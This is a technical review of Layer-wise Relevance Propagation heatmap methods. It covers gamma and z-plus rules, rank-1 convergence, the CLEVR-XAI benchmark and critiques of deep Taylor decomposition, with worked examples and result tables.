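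| γ | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Amplification at h1 | Class difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.76 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 2.97 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Very large (z-plus) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns fall together because the negative contributions that cause the noise also distinguish the classes. In this network, the class difference never drops below 1 because h1 and h2 get their positive contributions from different inputs. When neurons get positive contributions from the same inputs, as they usually do in large networks, both z-plus and a sufficiently large γ shrink the difference at every layer.

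The ranking of the inputs also depends on γ. The two inputs are equally relevant when γ is about 0.34, but x1 is more relevant at lower values and x2 at higher ones. Nothing in the network or the image determines whether a user should set γ above or below 0.34.

Sixt and colleagues found the same trade-off in the alpha-beta rule: the setting that converged least, α = 5 and β = 4, also gave noisier heatmaps. They had picked this setting after simulating chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The chains still converged when the negative entries were weighted by less than about 4. They did not test the gamma rule. Since it approaches z-plus, it must approach the same convergence, but how fast it does so in a trained network would have to be measured.

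### Bounds on relevance values

Binder, who co-wrote the founding LRP paper, studies the same matrix products with Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025). They ask how large relevance values can become, because this limits how many randomly altered copies of an image a user must average to get a stable heatmap.

For z-plus the answer is simple. If one unit of relevance enters at the top, every value below lies between 0 and 1. For the alpha-beta rule with β above zero, the values in a network of n layers span a range of at most

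2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

With five layers and β = 1, the bound is 768. This is loose, but it does not depend on the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient grows with the size of the weights in every layer.

The gamma rule needs an extra condition because its denominator can come close to zero. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 1 and −11 and is active only because of a large positive bias. Without the bias, the denominator is (1 + γ) − 11, or γ − 10. At γ = 9 it is −1, and the neuron passes −10 times its relevance to the first input and 11 times its relevance to the second. At γ = 10 the rule divides by zero. At γ = 1,000 the shares are a harmless 1.01 and −0.01, so raising γ from zero can make a heatmap worse before making it better.

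Binder and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that γ be greater than 1 and that the negative contributions to each neuron, divided by √γ, be smaller in magnitude than the positive ones. In the example, γ would have to exceed 121. An active ReLU neuron without a bias meets the condition for any γ above 1, because its positive contributions outweigh its negative ones. A neuron with a bias or a different activation function may not meet it.

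The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images in which heatmaps got worse when β was too high or γ too low. For the image transformer SwinV2-Tiny, the paper gives γ = 10 as an example of too low a value and γ = 1,000 as an appropriate one. It also introduces an automatically tuned version of the γ rule called lifted gamma.

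The paper tests stability by averaging heatmaps over two separate sets of 25 noisy copies of an image, scaling the two averages to equal length, and comparing them. On SwinV2-Tiny with γ fixed at 1,000, the two averages differed about five times as much as the gradient's did. With the lifted version they differed about half as much. The tuning made little difference on ResNet-50, where the fixed rule was already about as stable as the gradient.

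None of this rules out the convergence described by the rank-1 theorem. An upper bound limits how far a layer can stretch relevance, but convergence depends on how much more the layers shrink some directions than others, so a chain of matrices can respect every bound and still turn all inputs into the same pattern. Z-plus has the tightest bounds, and Sixt and colleagues proved that it converges. Stability under averaging does not show class sensitivity either, since a heatmap that ignored the class entirely could be very stable.

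Tuning γ may even reduce class sensitivity. With γ = 1,000, the small network's relevances match those of the class-insensitive z-plus rule to three decimal places. If values this large do well in occlusion tests, users who follow the tests will end up close to z-plus. Binder and colleagues see the independence from weight size as a strength, and use it to explain why randomizing a network's weights changes LRP heatmaps little. There is a separate dispute about whether this shows robustness or a failure to describe the network.

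### Choosing a rule by its results

All of these rules are compatible with conservation, so users need another way to choose among them. For years they chose by how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that composite heatmaps correspond more to an "intuitive expectation" of where relevance should go, assuming that the network understands objects.

When developers choose a rule because it puts relevance on objects, its heatmaps become weaker evidence of how the network decides. Suppose a network recognizes boats by the water around them. Such a rule may highlight the boat anyway, and the user will miss the fault that the heatmap was supposed to reveal. Sixt and colleagues point to a possible case. Networks trained on ImageNet depend more on texture than on shape, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, yet many LRP-like methods mainly highlight contours.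 People find contours convincing because they recognize objects by them.

A benchmark is less subjective, but the result depends on which one is chosen. The box measure favours composites, whereas uniform z-plus later did better on the CLEVR scenes. Pahde (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, searches systematically for good rule settings but concedes that a "good" explanation is only vaguely defined and that many available metrics partly contradict one another. Castillo's EVO-LRP (2025) uses an evolutionary search to tune LRP's parameters for a chosen metric, such as faithfulness or sparseness. The tuned rules beat traditional methods on these metrics, and their explanations were highly sensitive to the class.

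Tuning LRP's settings for sparseness only makes the heatmap tidier. Tuning them for faithfulness in an occlusion test is easier to defend, because the test involves the network's own responses. But the search selects settings that score well on that test, so only a different test can confirm that the heatmap describes the network. The best setting for one network may also be poor for another, as the gamma rule's behaviour on SwinV2-Tiny and ResNet-50 suggests.

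A theory could determine the choice of rule instead. In *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026), including two of LRP's original developers, Lapuschkin and Samek, write that backward methods such as gradients and LRP still "lack a shared framework" for comparing their calculations. They derive the gradient and the whole alpha-beta family from a single two-player game on the network, with different equilibria producing different rules. This gives the rules a common basis, but a user who wants one heatmap must still choose an equilibrium.

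Adjusting a method until it gives good results is acceptable in principle. People calibrate thermometers this way, by checking them against known temperatures. The box measure lacks a known reference of this kind, because a box marks where an object is, and the network may have used something else.

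## Testing heatmaps against known answers (2020–2022)

Photographs cannot provide a known answer to test a heatmap against, because nobody knows for certain which part of a photograph a network used. Computer-generated scenes come closer. In *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Osman, Arras and Samek (2020) rendered scenes of simple objects and wrote questions whose answers depend on a single object. They then expanded the work into CLEVR-XAI, a public benchmark on which LRP outscored ten other methods.

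The winning version of LRP used the z-plus rule in every hidden layer. According to the rank-1 theorem, this rule's heatmaps hardly depend on the class. Osman and colleagues at Fraunhofer HHI concluded that the theorem might matter little in practice. Two of the theorem's three authors repeated the experiment and disagreed.

### Scenes with a known target

CLEVR is an older collection of artificial images for testing visual reasoning in networks. Its objects come in three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. A short program generates each question. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program selects the tiny objects, then the cyan ones, then the spheres, and returns the material of the one that remains. Running the program therefore identifies the object that determines the answer.

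Osman and colleagues rendered each scene a second time, with the lights off and a different flat colour for every object, to get the target object's exact outline. From this render they made a mask of the target's pixels and a looser mask that covers all objects. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 simple questions about one object, and 100,000 complex questions that can involve several.

The network receives images of 128 × 128 pixels. The target of a simple question covers 428 pixels on average, or 2.6% of the image, so a heatmap that spread relevance evenly would put about 2.6% of the relevance on the target.

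In *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, Samek says his team knows "exactly what the model has to look at". This is most clearly true of questions about colour, because a network could partly infer an object's shape from its shadow, which the masks leave out. Osman and colleagues therefore checked the colour questions separately and found almost the same scores, which suggests shadows made little difference.

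### The network and the two measures

They tested the methods on a relation network, which compares parts of a scene in pairs. Four convolutional layers turn the image into a small grid of features, and an LSTM turns the question into an embedding of 128 numbers. The network attaches this embedding to every possible pair of grid positions and passes each pair through the same four dense layers. It then adds up the outputs, and three more dense layers turn the sum into scores for 28 possible answers, such as "metal", "cube" or "yes".

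The network correctly answered 93.3% of the questions in the original CLEVR test and 98.2% of the benchmark's simple questions. Osman and colleagues scored heatmaps only for questions the network answered correctly, and always used heatmaps that explained the answer it had given.

They used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that lies inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. If the mask has 400 pixels and 300 of the 400 most relevant pixels lie inside it, the rank accuracy is 0.75.

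Mass accuracy depends heavily on how the experimenter combines the relevances of a pixel's three colour channels. Adding their squares gave the highest scores, because squaring favours high values. If a pixel on the target has relevance 3 and a pixel beside it has relevance 1, the target has 75% of the relevance before squaring and 90% after. In the first version of the study, z-plus scored 0.80 with squares but only 0.53 to 0.56 with the five other ways of combining channels. The score for integrated gradients fell from 0.68 to about 0.4, so z-plus still scored higher. Because of the squaring, a mass accuracy of 0.80 does not mean that LRP assigned 80% of the answer's score to the target.

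### What the benchmark found

This table gives the final results for simple questions. The box rule is a version of LRP for the pixel layer that accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the features and gradients of a late convolutional layer.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, target | Mass accuracy, all objects | Mass accuracy, targets over 1,000 pixels |
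|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (z-plus, with the box rule for pixels) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| z-plus in all layers | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

LRP put 85% of its squared relevance on the target, 11% on other objects and 4% on the background. Integrated gradients put equally little on the background but 26% on other objects.

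The differences between methods were smaller for large targets, where even the plain gradient reached 0.82. Osman and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low score to the way it averages gradients. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably also contributed, since the small targets cover only 189 pixels on average. For targets over 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55.

Osman and colleagues tuned each method on the same simple questions they used to compare the methods. This favours methods with many settings, such as LRP. It also makes the results look better than an ordinary user could expect. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with a reference image in the average colour of the training images, but only 0.27 with the black image its inventors used.

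Osman and colleagues tested the complex questions with the settings they had chosen for the simple ones. With a narrow mask of the objects that each question singles out, LRP scored 0.82, integrated gradients 0.67 and gradient times input 0.39. LRP's lead therefore does not come only from tuning on the simple questions, but this is a partial check because both sets of questions use the same scenes and the same network.

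Among the LRP rules, z-plus in all hidden layers did best. Using the epsilon rule in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results, and using it in all dense layers gave consistently worse results. Using it throughout the network did very poorly, as its near-equivalence to gradient times input suggests.

This ranking differs from the one for photographs. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had found that applying a single rule throughout VGG-16 gave heatmaps that hardly differed between classes, and that composite rules put more relevance on the right object. The relevant object in those photographs depends on the class being explained, whereas in a CLEVR scene it depends on the question, and the possible answers to a simple question all concern the same object. A rule can therefore score well on CLEVR even if its heatmaps don't depend on which answer is being explained.

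### The reply to the rank-1 result

Sixt and colleagues had concluded that z-plus and similar rules do not faithfully explain the decisions of deep networks. Osman and colleagues replied that their heatmaps did follow the objects that mattered, and more closely when the network was more confident. LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for answers with a probability above 0.99999. They suggested that convergence to a rank-1 matrix might become important only in networks with very many layers. They saw no sign that the convergence made the heatmaps worse than gradient-based ones in their own network, which has 12 layers by their count.

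The suggestion about depth does not fit the 2020 measurements, in which z-plus had already converged in a network with four convolutional and two dense layers. The link with confidence does not contradict the theorem, because it holds across different questions and scenes. The theorem predicts what happens when the scene and question stay the same and only the explained answer changes, which the benchmark never tested.

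Osman and colleagues also used their results to question the parameter randomization test. Guided backpropagation had failed that test but did fairly well on CLEVR-XAI, while Grad-CAM had passed it but came last on CLEVR-XAI. They suspected that randomizing a network's weights makes the test too remote from the prediction being explained. But the two tests could also disagree because they measure different things. Doing well on CLEVR-XAI requires a sharp heatmap that stays on the target object, which a coarse method like Grad-CAM cannot produce even if it responds to every weight.

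### The same scene with a different answer

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, made the missing comparison. The repository for *CLEVR-XAI* provides the scenes and masks but lists the heatmap code as still to come. Sixt and Landgraf trained their own relation network from a public implementation and computed z-plus heatmaps with a standard library. Their network reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the original's 93.3%.

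They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with heatmaps made after giving the network a different question. They scaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and measured the differences pixel by pixel.

Explaining the wrong answer did not visibly change the heatmaps, but changing the question moved the relevance to other parts of the scene. Most pixels differed little in either case, as expected for scenes that are mostly background. However, changing the question produced about ten times as many pixels with a difference close to 1, the maximum.

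The replication reproduced the original finding that z-plus heatmaps mark the relevant object. But the heatmap for a wrong answer marks the same object, so this finding does not refute the critics.

### How the question reaches the heatmap

The explanation is that the question enters the network before the first dense layer. In Sixt and Landgraf's version, the image features form an 8 × 8 grid, so there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of positions, and the network attaches the question embedding to each pair. Because the network learned to process images and questions together, the embedding for a question about a cyan sphere fits the features of a cyan sphere better than those of other objects, so pairs that include the sphere produce stronger activity in the layers above.

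The z-plus rule uses the network's activations to pass relevance down, so changing the question changes how the dense layers divide the relevance. Explaining a different answer to the same question changes only where the relevance starts at the output, and the layers below remove most of that difference.

The step where the network adds up the pairs is particularly important. Suppose a scene contains only a cube and a ball, and treat each object as a single item instead of a member of pairs. Two features in the sum have a value of 10 each. When the question is about the cube, the cube contributes 9 to the first feature and 8 to the second, and the ball contributes the rest. When the question is about the ball, the contributions are the other way round. Let the answer "red" depend only on the first feature and "blue" only on the second. Z-plus divides each feature's relevance in proportion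 to the contributions:

| Question | Answer explained | Relevance on the cube | Relevance on the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the cube | "red" | 90% | 10% |
| About the cube | "blue" | 80% | 20% |
| About the ball | "red" | 10% | 90% |
| About the ball | "blue" | 20% | 80% |

In this example, the question influences the heatmap far more than the answer does, even though the two answers use entirely different features. The real network has three dense layers between the answers and the sum, and z-plus makes the relevances for different answers more alike at each layer. Both heatmaps for the first question would score highly against a mask around the cube, so the scores would not show whether the method had explained "red" or "blue".

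Sixt and Landgraf describe this as information leaking from the question into the heatmap. "Leaking" suggests a fault, but the network needs the question to find the right object, so a heatmap that changes with the question reflects something the network does. The heatmap still leaves out how the last layers turn information about that object into an answer.

### Finding the object and explaining the answer

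A heatmap that stays the same when the answer being explained is wrong is not always a mistake. If the question is about the colour of a cube, the evidence for "red" and the evidence against "blue" are both on the cube, so even a perfect method might highlight the same pixels for both answers. It could still give those pixels positive relevance for "red" and negative relevance for "blue", which z-plus cannot do because it assigns no negative relevance.

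Sixt and Landgraf also argue that a user may reasonably want to know what evidence a scene contains for "sphere" even when the network's output is "cube". In such a network, a rounded outline might count slightly toward "sphere" and the corners much more strongly toward "cube". A heatmap that looks the same for both answers cannot show which features support which answer.

However, they tested only z-plus. Their experiment cannot show how much the heatmaps for two answers should differ in this network, because it included no heatmaps from a class-sensitive rule such as LRP-0. The evidence that z-plus itself removes the difference comes mainly from the 2020 measurements, in which the relevance in the upper layers was replaced with random numbers.

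Osman and colleagues give two examples of how a heatmap can help explain a wrong answer. In one, the network was asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". LRP assigned no relevance to the ball and highlighted a small brown cylinder instead. The network probably picked the wrong object, which the heatmap makes easy to see.

In the other scene, the question was about the colour of a small red ball, and the network again answered "brown". LRP's mass accuracy was 0.88, so the heatmap was mostly on the ball. This suggests that the network located the ball but got its colour wrong. The heatmap doesn't show why, and a z-plus heatmap for "red" would probably have looked the same. Anyone trying to correct the error would need to examine the later layers, where the colour is selected.

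Sixt and Landgraf conclude more broadly that if someone retrained only the last layers for a new task, the z-plus heatmaps would not change and could not explain the new model. This claim is too strong for a finite network, where convergence is never quite complete, but the change in the heatmaps might well be too small to see.

They add that the heatmap would also fail to show that someone had altered the network to answer "sphere" instead of "cube". This objection applies when the altered layers rely on different features of the object. But if someone merely swapped the output weights of the two answers, the network would give the new answer for the same reasons as the old one, so a correct heatmap of its answer should stay the same.

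Zheng and colleagues suggest that these heatmaps represent the input information a network uses in its decision, and should not be read as scores for individual inputs. This fits the CLEVR results well. A z-plus heatmap can show that information about the ball reached the later layers, even though its values do not measure how much each pixel favoured "brown" over "red".

LRP's developers have since measured the two properties separately. Pahde's evaluation framework, which Samek also worked on, includes CLEVR-XAI and a relation network. It classifies mass and rank accuracy as localization measures and puts the random-logit test, which explains a different class, in another category.

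## Does deep Taylor decomposition justify the rules? (2015–2022)

LRP's developers also defended z-plus by deriving it from deep Taylor decomposition. A 2022 overview of explanation methods, which Samek co-wrote, listed LRP's "theoretical underpinning" among its main advantages. Sixt and Landgraf examined this theory in the same paper as their repeat of the CLEVR experiment, and concluded that it can justify "virtually any explanation".

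### Expanding one neuron

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a function with a straight-line approximation around a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

If x̃ is a root point, meaning f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum divide the score among the inputs. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a picture of a building. A good root point would be the same picture with the building blurred, so that the two pictures differ only in the building.

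Searching for such a point is slow for a whole network and may fail. When Montavon and colleagues tried it on pairs of handwritten digits, the expansion also lost a large part of the score. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time, which makes the search easy.

Take a ReLU neuron j whose relevance equals its output, a_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j), with a bias b_j of zero or less. Start at the actual input x and move in some direction v until the neuron's sum reaches zero. This gives the root point

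x̃ = x − t·v, where t = a_j / Σ_k v_k·w_kj

The neuron's slope with respect to input i is w_ij, so the expansion assigns that input w_ij·(x_i − x̃_i), which equals

R_i = (v_i·w_ij / Σ_k v_k·w_kj) · R_j

The shares add up to R_j for every direction that leads to a root. The direction determines the rule:

- The w-squared rule moves along the neuron's own weights, v_i = w_ij, and reaches the nearest root. Relevance is then proportional to w_ij².
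- LRP-0 moves straight towards zero, v_i = x_i.
- Z-plus reduces only the inputs with positive weights, so v_i = x_i for those inputs and 0 for the others.

In the small network from the first section, neuron h1 has weights 2 and −0.5, inputs 1 and 2, and an output of 1. The output weight doubles this value, so the relevance of h1 is 2. The doubling also doubles the shares but does not change the root points.

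| Rule | Direction | Root point | h1's relevance to x1 | h1's relevance to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared | (2, −0.5) | (0.53, 2.12) | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| LRP-0 | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 4 | −2 |
| z-plus | (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Montavon and colleagues choose the direction in which to search for a root point mainly by the range of the inputs. They use the w-squared rule where inputs can take any value. Hidden layers receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so they use the z-plus rule there because its root point is never negative either. A similar argument gives the box rule for pixels, whose values are bounded.

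The condition on the bias is needed because a neuron with positive weights and a positive bias never reaches zero on non-negative inputs, so it has no root in the permitted range. Trained networks often have positive biases. For the photograph classifiers CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, Montavon and colleagues treated these biases as extra neurons that absorb relevance, although their derivation does not allow positive biases. In their 2017 tutorial, they advise readers to keep all biases at or below zero during training.

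### What the conditions leave open

Montavon and colleagues ask for conservation, for relevances that are never negative, and for root points within the range of the inputs. Sixt and Landgraf object that these conditions do not determine the root. The small network shows how much freedom remains. If its inputs cannot be negative, all the root points in this table meet all three conditions:

| Root for h1 | Root for h2 | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Rule |
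|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 3 | z-plus |
| (0.53, 2.12) | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.48 | 2.52 | w-squared |
| (0.75, 3) | (2.5, 1.25) | 2.5 | 2.5 | flat rule |
| (0.5, 2) | (4, 2) | 5 | 0 | no standard rule |
| (1, 4) | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 5 | no standard rule |

The last two rows give the entire score to one input or the other. Root points between these extremes produce every other non-negative division of the score, so in this network the three conditions exclude only negative relevance. Even the flat rule, which does not use what a layer has learned, has suitable root points.

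The range of the inputs does limit how much relevance a neuron can pass to some of them. An input with a positive weight can fall only to zero, so the relevance it receives cannot exceed its own contribution. An input with a negative weight can rise indefinitely if it comes from a ReLU, but a pixel has a maximum value. If x2 could not exceed 3, for instance, h1 could pass at most half of its relevance to x2.

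Montavon and colleagues say that a good root should differ as little as possible from the input. Choosing the nearest root would settle which rule to use, but in this network it favors the w-squared rule, whose roots are already non-negative, over z-plus. For h1, the w-squared root is 0.485 from the input and the z-plus root is 0.5 from it. They explain that the nearest root within a limited range can be hard to find, so they search only along a particular line. This makes z-plus easy to compute but does not show that it divides relevance correctly.

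They also concede that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest implicitly. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only attributions that satisfy a set of four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result.

Knowing about the data could narrow the choice. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016), Kindermans and colleagues match different propagation rules to different assumptions about how signal and noise produce the inputs. A user who knows which assumption holds has a reason to prefer one direction, but the heatmap then describes the data as well as the network, as PatternAttribution's does.

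### From one layer to many

With one hidden layer, a hidden neuron's relevance is its output times a fixed weight, so the expansion above is exact. In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance also depends on how later layers process its output, and the theory needs an assumption about that dependence.

Montavon and colleagues assume that the relevance of each neuron is its output times a positive constant, R_j = a_j·c_j. They can then multiply the neuron's weights and bias by c_j to get an imaginary neuron whose output is R_j, and expand it as before. The constant cancels from the fraction, so the rules for one layer still apply.

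Under z-plus, the supposed constant for neuron j is

c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ · (a_k / Σ_i a_i·w_ik⁺) · c_k

Here k runs over the neurons in the layer above, and i over all the neurons that feed them. This quantity is positive, but it varies because it contains the activations. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argue that it is nearly constant because a_j affects it only through two nested sums, which dilute a_j's influence.

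The small network is too narrow for much dilution, but it shows that the factor c, which the assumption treats as constant, can vary under z-plus. As long as both hidden neurons are active, z-plus gives x1 a relevance of 4·x1 − x2, so c = 4 − x2/x1. This is 2 at the original input and rises to 3 if x1 doubles. Under LRP-0, the relevance of x1 is 3·x1, so the factor stays at 3. The assumption is therefore exact for LRP-0 within a linear region, but only approximate for z-plus, the rule that Montavon and colleagues used it to support. The problem with LRP-0 is that its factor is the gradient, which can be negative.

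The dilution argument does not cover the change needed to reach the z-plus root. In a wide layer, changing a single activation probably has little effect on c_j, but the root search reduces all of a neuron's positive inputs together. Other neurons share those inputs, so many activations change at once. Sixt and Landgraf add that no constant can hold for all inputs, though they allow that the approximation might hold locally if the root stays in the same linear region as the input.

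Montavon and colleagues also tested a version without this assumption, in which a small trained model predicts each upper neuron's relevance from the activations below. On digits, its heatmaps were about as good as those from the constant factor. This suggests the approximation did little harm there, although the network had only two layers of ReLUs.

The 2015 derivation requires the z-plus rule in every layer except the lowest, so it does not cover the composite rules that the developers later recommended. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the developers' 2019 overview of LRP justifies those rules with looser considerations, such as how far relevance spreads. The overview also advises users to ask which explanation a person finds "most understandable".

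### Root points and linear regions

Sixt and Landgraf prove four propositions about deep Taylor decomposition in its general form, without the constant factor. The first concerns where root points may lie. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a first-order expansion is exact within a single linear region. In another region the slope may be quite different, and the error has no bound.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer, which was supposed to make suitable roots easier to find, cannot enlarge the region from which roots can be chosen. Their proof starts at the output, where the relevance is the logit and so has the same linear regions as the network. One layer down, a root must be valid both for that layer and for the relevance above it. Each step can therefore only preserve or shrink the permitted region, which stays within the network's own linear region. In the worst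 case, the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, which can leave very little room around any one input.

The proposition is stricter than the developers' procedure requires, because it treats all the relevances in a layer together, while deep Taylor decomposition uses a separate root for each neuron. Suppose the small network had a third hidden neuron, ReLU(x1 − 0.8), with an output weight of 1. Moving to the z-plus root for h1, (0.5, 2), switches this neuron off and changes the network's gradient from (4, 1) to (3, 1), which means the root is outside the input's linear region. But the relevance of h1 is still twice its output, so the expansion of h1 remains exact.

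For a network with one hidden layer, Sixt and Landgraf themselves accept any root on the side where the neuron being explained is active. With more layers, switching off one neuron can change how the upper layers use another, so a root outside the input's linear region can cause errors.

### Constant root points

The second proposition covers root points that stay the same when the input changes slightly. The relevances are then

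R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the explained logit and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If x̃ is zero and no relevance remains there, this is gradient times input. Sixt and Landgraf thus extend the 2016 result for LRP-0 to every choice of constant root points.

The proof differentiates each layer's relevance, which is a slope multiplied by the distance from the root, a − ã. By the product rule, the derivative has one term for the change in distance and another for the change in slope. The slope is constant within a linear region, so the second term is zero. The root is also constant, so the distance changes exactly as much as the activation does, and the first term is just the slope. The chain rule multiplies the layers' slopes into the gradient. The roots chosen in the upper layers drop out, leaving only the root at the input.

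In the small network, the gradient is (3, 1). A constant root of (0.5, 1) gives relevances of 3·0.5 = 1.5 and 1·1 = 1. They add up to 2.5, the drop in the score from the input to the root.

Using one fixed root for each linear region would be reasonable, because a user would need to search for one only once per region. But the heatmap could still jump at the boundary between two regions, as it does with gradient times input. The theory therefore does not guarantee the greater stability its developers wanted.

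### Root points that move with the input

The z-plus root varies with the input. For h1 it is (x2/4, x2), so it changes with x2. The third proposition shows that such changes affect the heatmap.

A single neuron in an upper layer is enough to see why. Suppose its output is a = 2, its root is ã = 1, and the slope is 1, so its relevance is a − ã = 1. The layer below needs to know how this relevance changes with a, which depends on what the root does:

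| How the root is chosen | Root at a = 2 | Relevance at a = 2 | Slope of the relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ã = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ã = a/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ã = 3 − a | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three choices give the same root and relevance for the actual input. They differ only in the roots they give for slightly different inputs, but this changes the relevance that the layer below receives. In a layer with many neurons, raising some slopes and lowering others moves relevance from one part of the image to another.

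Sixt and Landgraf derive this from the same product rule. When the root moves, the change in a − ã contains the derivative of the root, which enters the relevance of the layer below. The theory does not restrict this derivative. They conclude that a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation, and that this makes the theory insufficient.

"Any explanation" is slightly too strong. If an input does not influence a neuron, its slope is zero and it gets no relevance from that neuron, wherever the root lies. A neuron in a convolutional network can therefore pass relevance only to the pixels that influence it. Requiring conservation in every layer would also rule out some ways of moving the root. But the objection holds even without unusual derivatives, because the table of roots for the small network shows that every non-negative split was possible.

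### Smooth activation functions

Linear regions exist because ReLU has a kink at zero. A smooth function such as softplus has no kink, so a Taylor expansion could use a root anywhere, though it might need many higher-order terms to be accurate. But according to the fourth proposition, the term that was zero for ReLU networks is no longer zero, because the slopes of a smooth network change with its input. Each step down the network differentiates the relevance again, so a network with n layers involves derivatives of order n.

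Making softplus resemble ReLU more closely does not remove the higher-order terms in the Taylor expansion. The second derivative of standard softplus at zero is 1/4, and it grows in proportion to the sharpness of the bend. Sixt and Landgraf show that higher-order terms appear and that their behaviour is unclear, but they do not prove that these terms ruin the heatmap. Montavon and colleagues had already set such terms aside in 2015, because most of them involve several pixels at once and are hard to divide among them.

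### An experiment with random weights

Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether the rules' root points lie in the same linear region as the input, using a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons. Its weights were random and its biases were zero or less. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1, and computed roots for LRP-0, the w-squared rule, z-plus and the gamma rule with γ = 1. They compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Two points in the same linear region must have the same gradient, so a difference proves that the root lies outside the input's region.

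No rule had all its roots inside the region. For the gamma rule, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. At 13.85% of them, the network's output was the same as at the input. Sixt and Landgraf note that such a root cannot explain the output. Some of these cases may be harmless, because the search returns the input when a neuron has no relevance to pass on.

The percentages are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a change in the network's gradient does not always make a neuron's expansion wrong, as the example with the third hidden neuron showed. Second, the published pseudocode places the roots differently from the formula in the paper. To find the distance to the root, the formula divides the neuron's output by Σ v·w, whereas the pseudocode divides the neuron's relevance by the same sum. For h1, whose output is 1 and whose relevance is 2, the formula gives the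 z-plus root (0.5, 2), where the neuron's output reaches zero. The pseudocode gives (0, 2), which is well past that point.

If the experiment followed the pseudocode, it did not test the roots the theory prescribes. Sixt and Landgraf found that their implementation matched a standard library to within 10⁻⁸, but both ways of placing the roots produce the same heatmap, so the match does not show which one the experiment used.

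Sixt and Landgraf did not train the network, arguing that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim. It is enough to disprove the claim that the rules always find valid roots. Testing whether the rules are approximately right for trained image classifiers would require measuring how large the errors are in such networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they have more linear regions. That is plausible, but the exponential growth they cite in the number of regions is a worst case.

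### Continuity as a defence

LRP's developers also had an argument for z-plus that does not depend on root points. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues say that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations if the network's output is continuous. They measure this by the largest ratio of the change in the heatmap to the change in the input.

Their example is a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

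y = 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5·ReLU(x2 − x1) + 0.5·ReLU(x1 + x2)

For inputs of 2.01 and 2, gradient times input gives relevances of 2.01 and 0. Swapping the inputs changes each by only 0.01 but moves the whole score from the first input to the second. The z-plus rule gives relevances of 1.01 and 1 before the swap, and 1 and 1.01 after it.

Continuity is an advantage for a user who wants stable heatmaps. But the jump in gradient times input is not a mistake, since a small change in the smaller number has no effect on the output. Continuity also doesn't single out z-plus, because spreading the score evenly over all inputs, which produces one of the absurd heatmaps in the developers' 2015 paper, is continuous too.

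Montavon (2019), in *Gradient-Based Vs. Propagation-Based Explanations*, also compared the two kinds of method using axioms. Both publications appeared before the four propositions, so they do not answer them. Sixt and Landgraf add that no review article on LRP, including the developers' 2021 reviews, had discussed the problems they raise.

### A rule can work without a derivation

The four propositions concern the justification of the rules and do not show that the rules work badly. LRP began as a heuristic, and a heuristic can still describe a network well. Even the developers' tutorial advises readers who are dissatisfied with heatmaps from the derived rules to try other rules and choose the best with an occlusion test.

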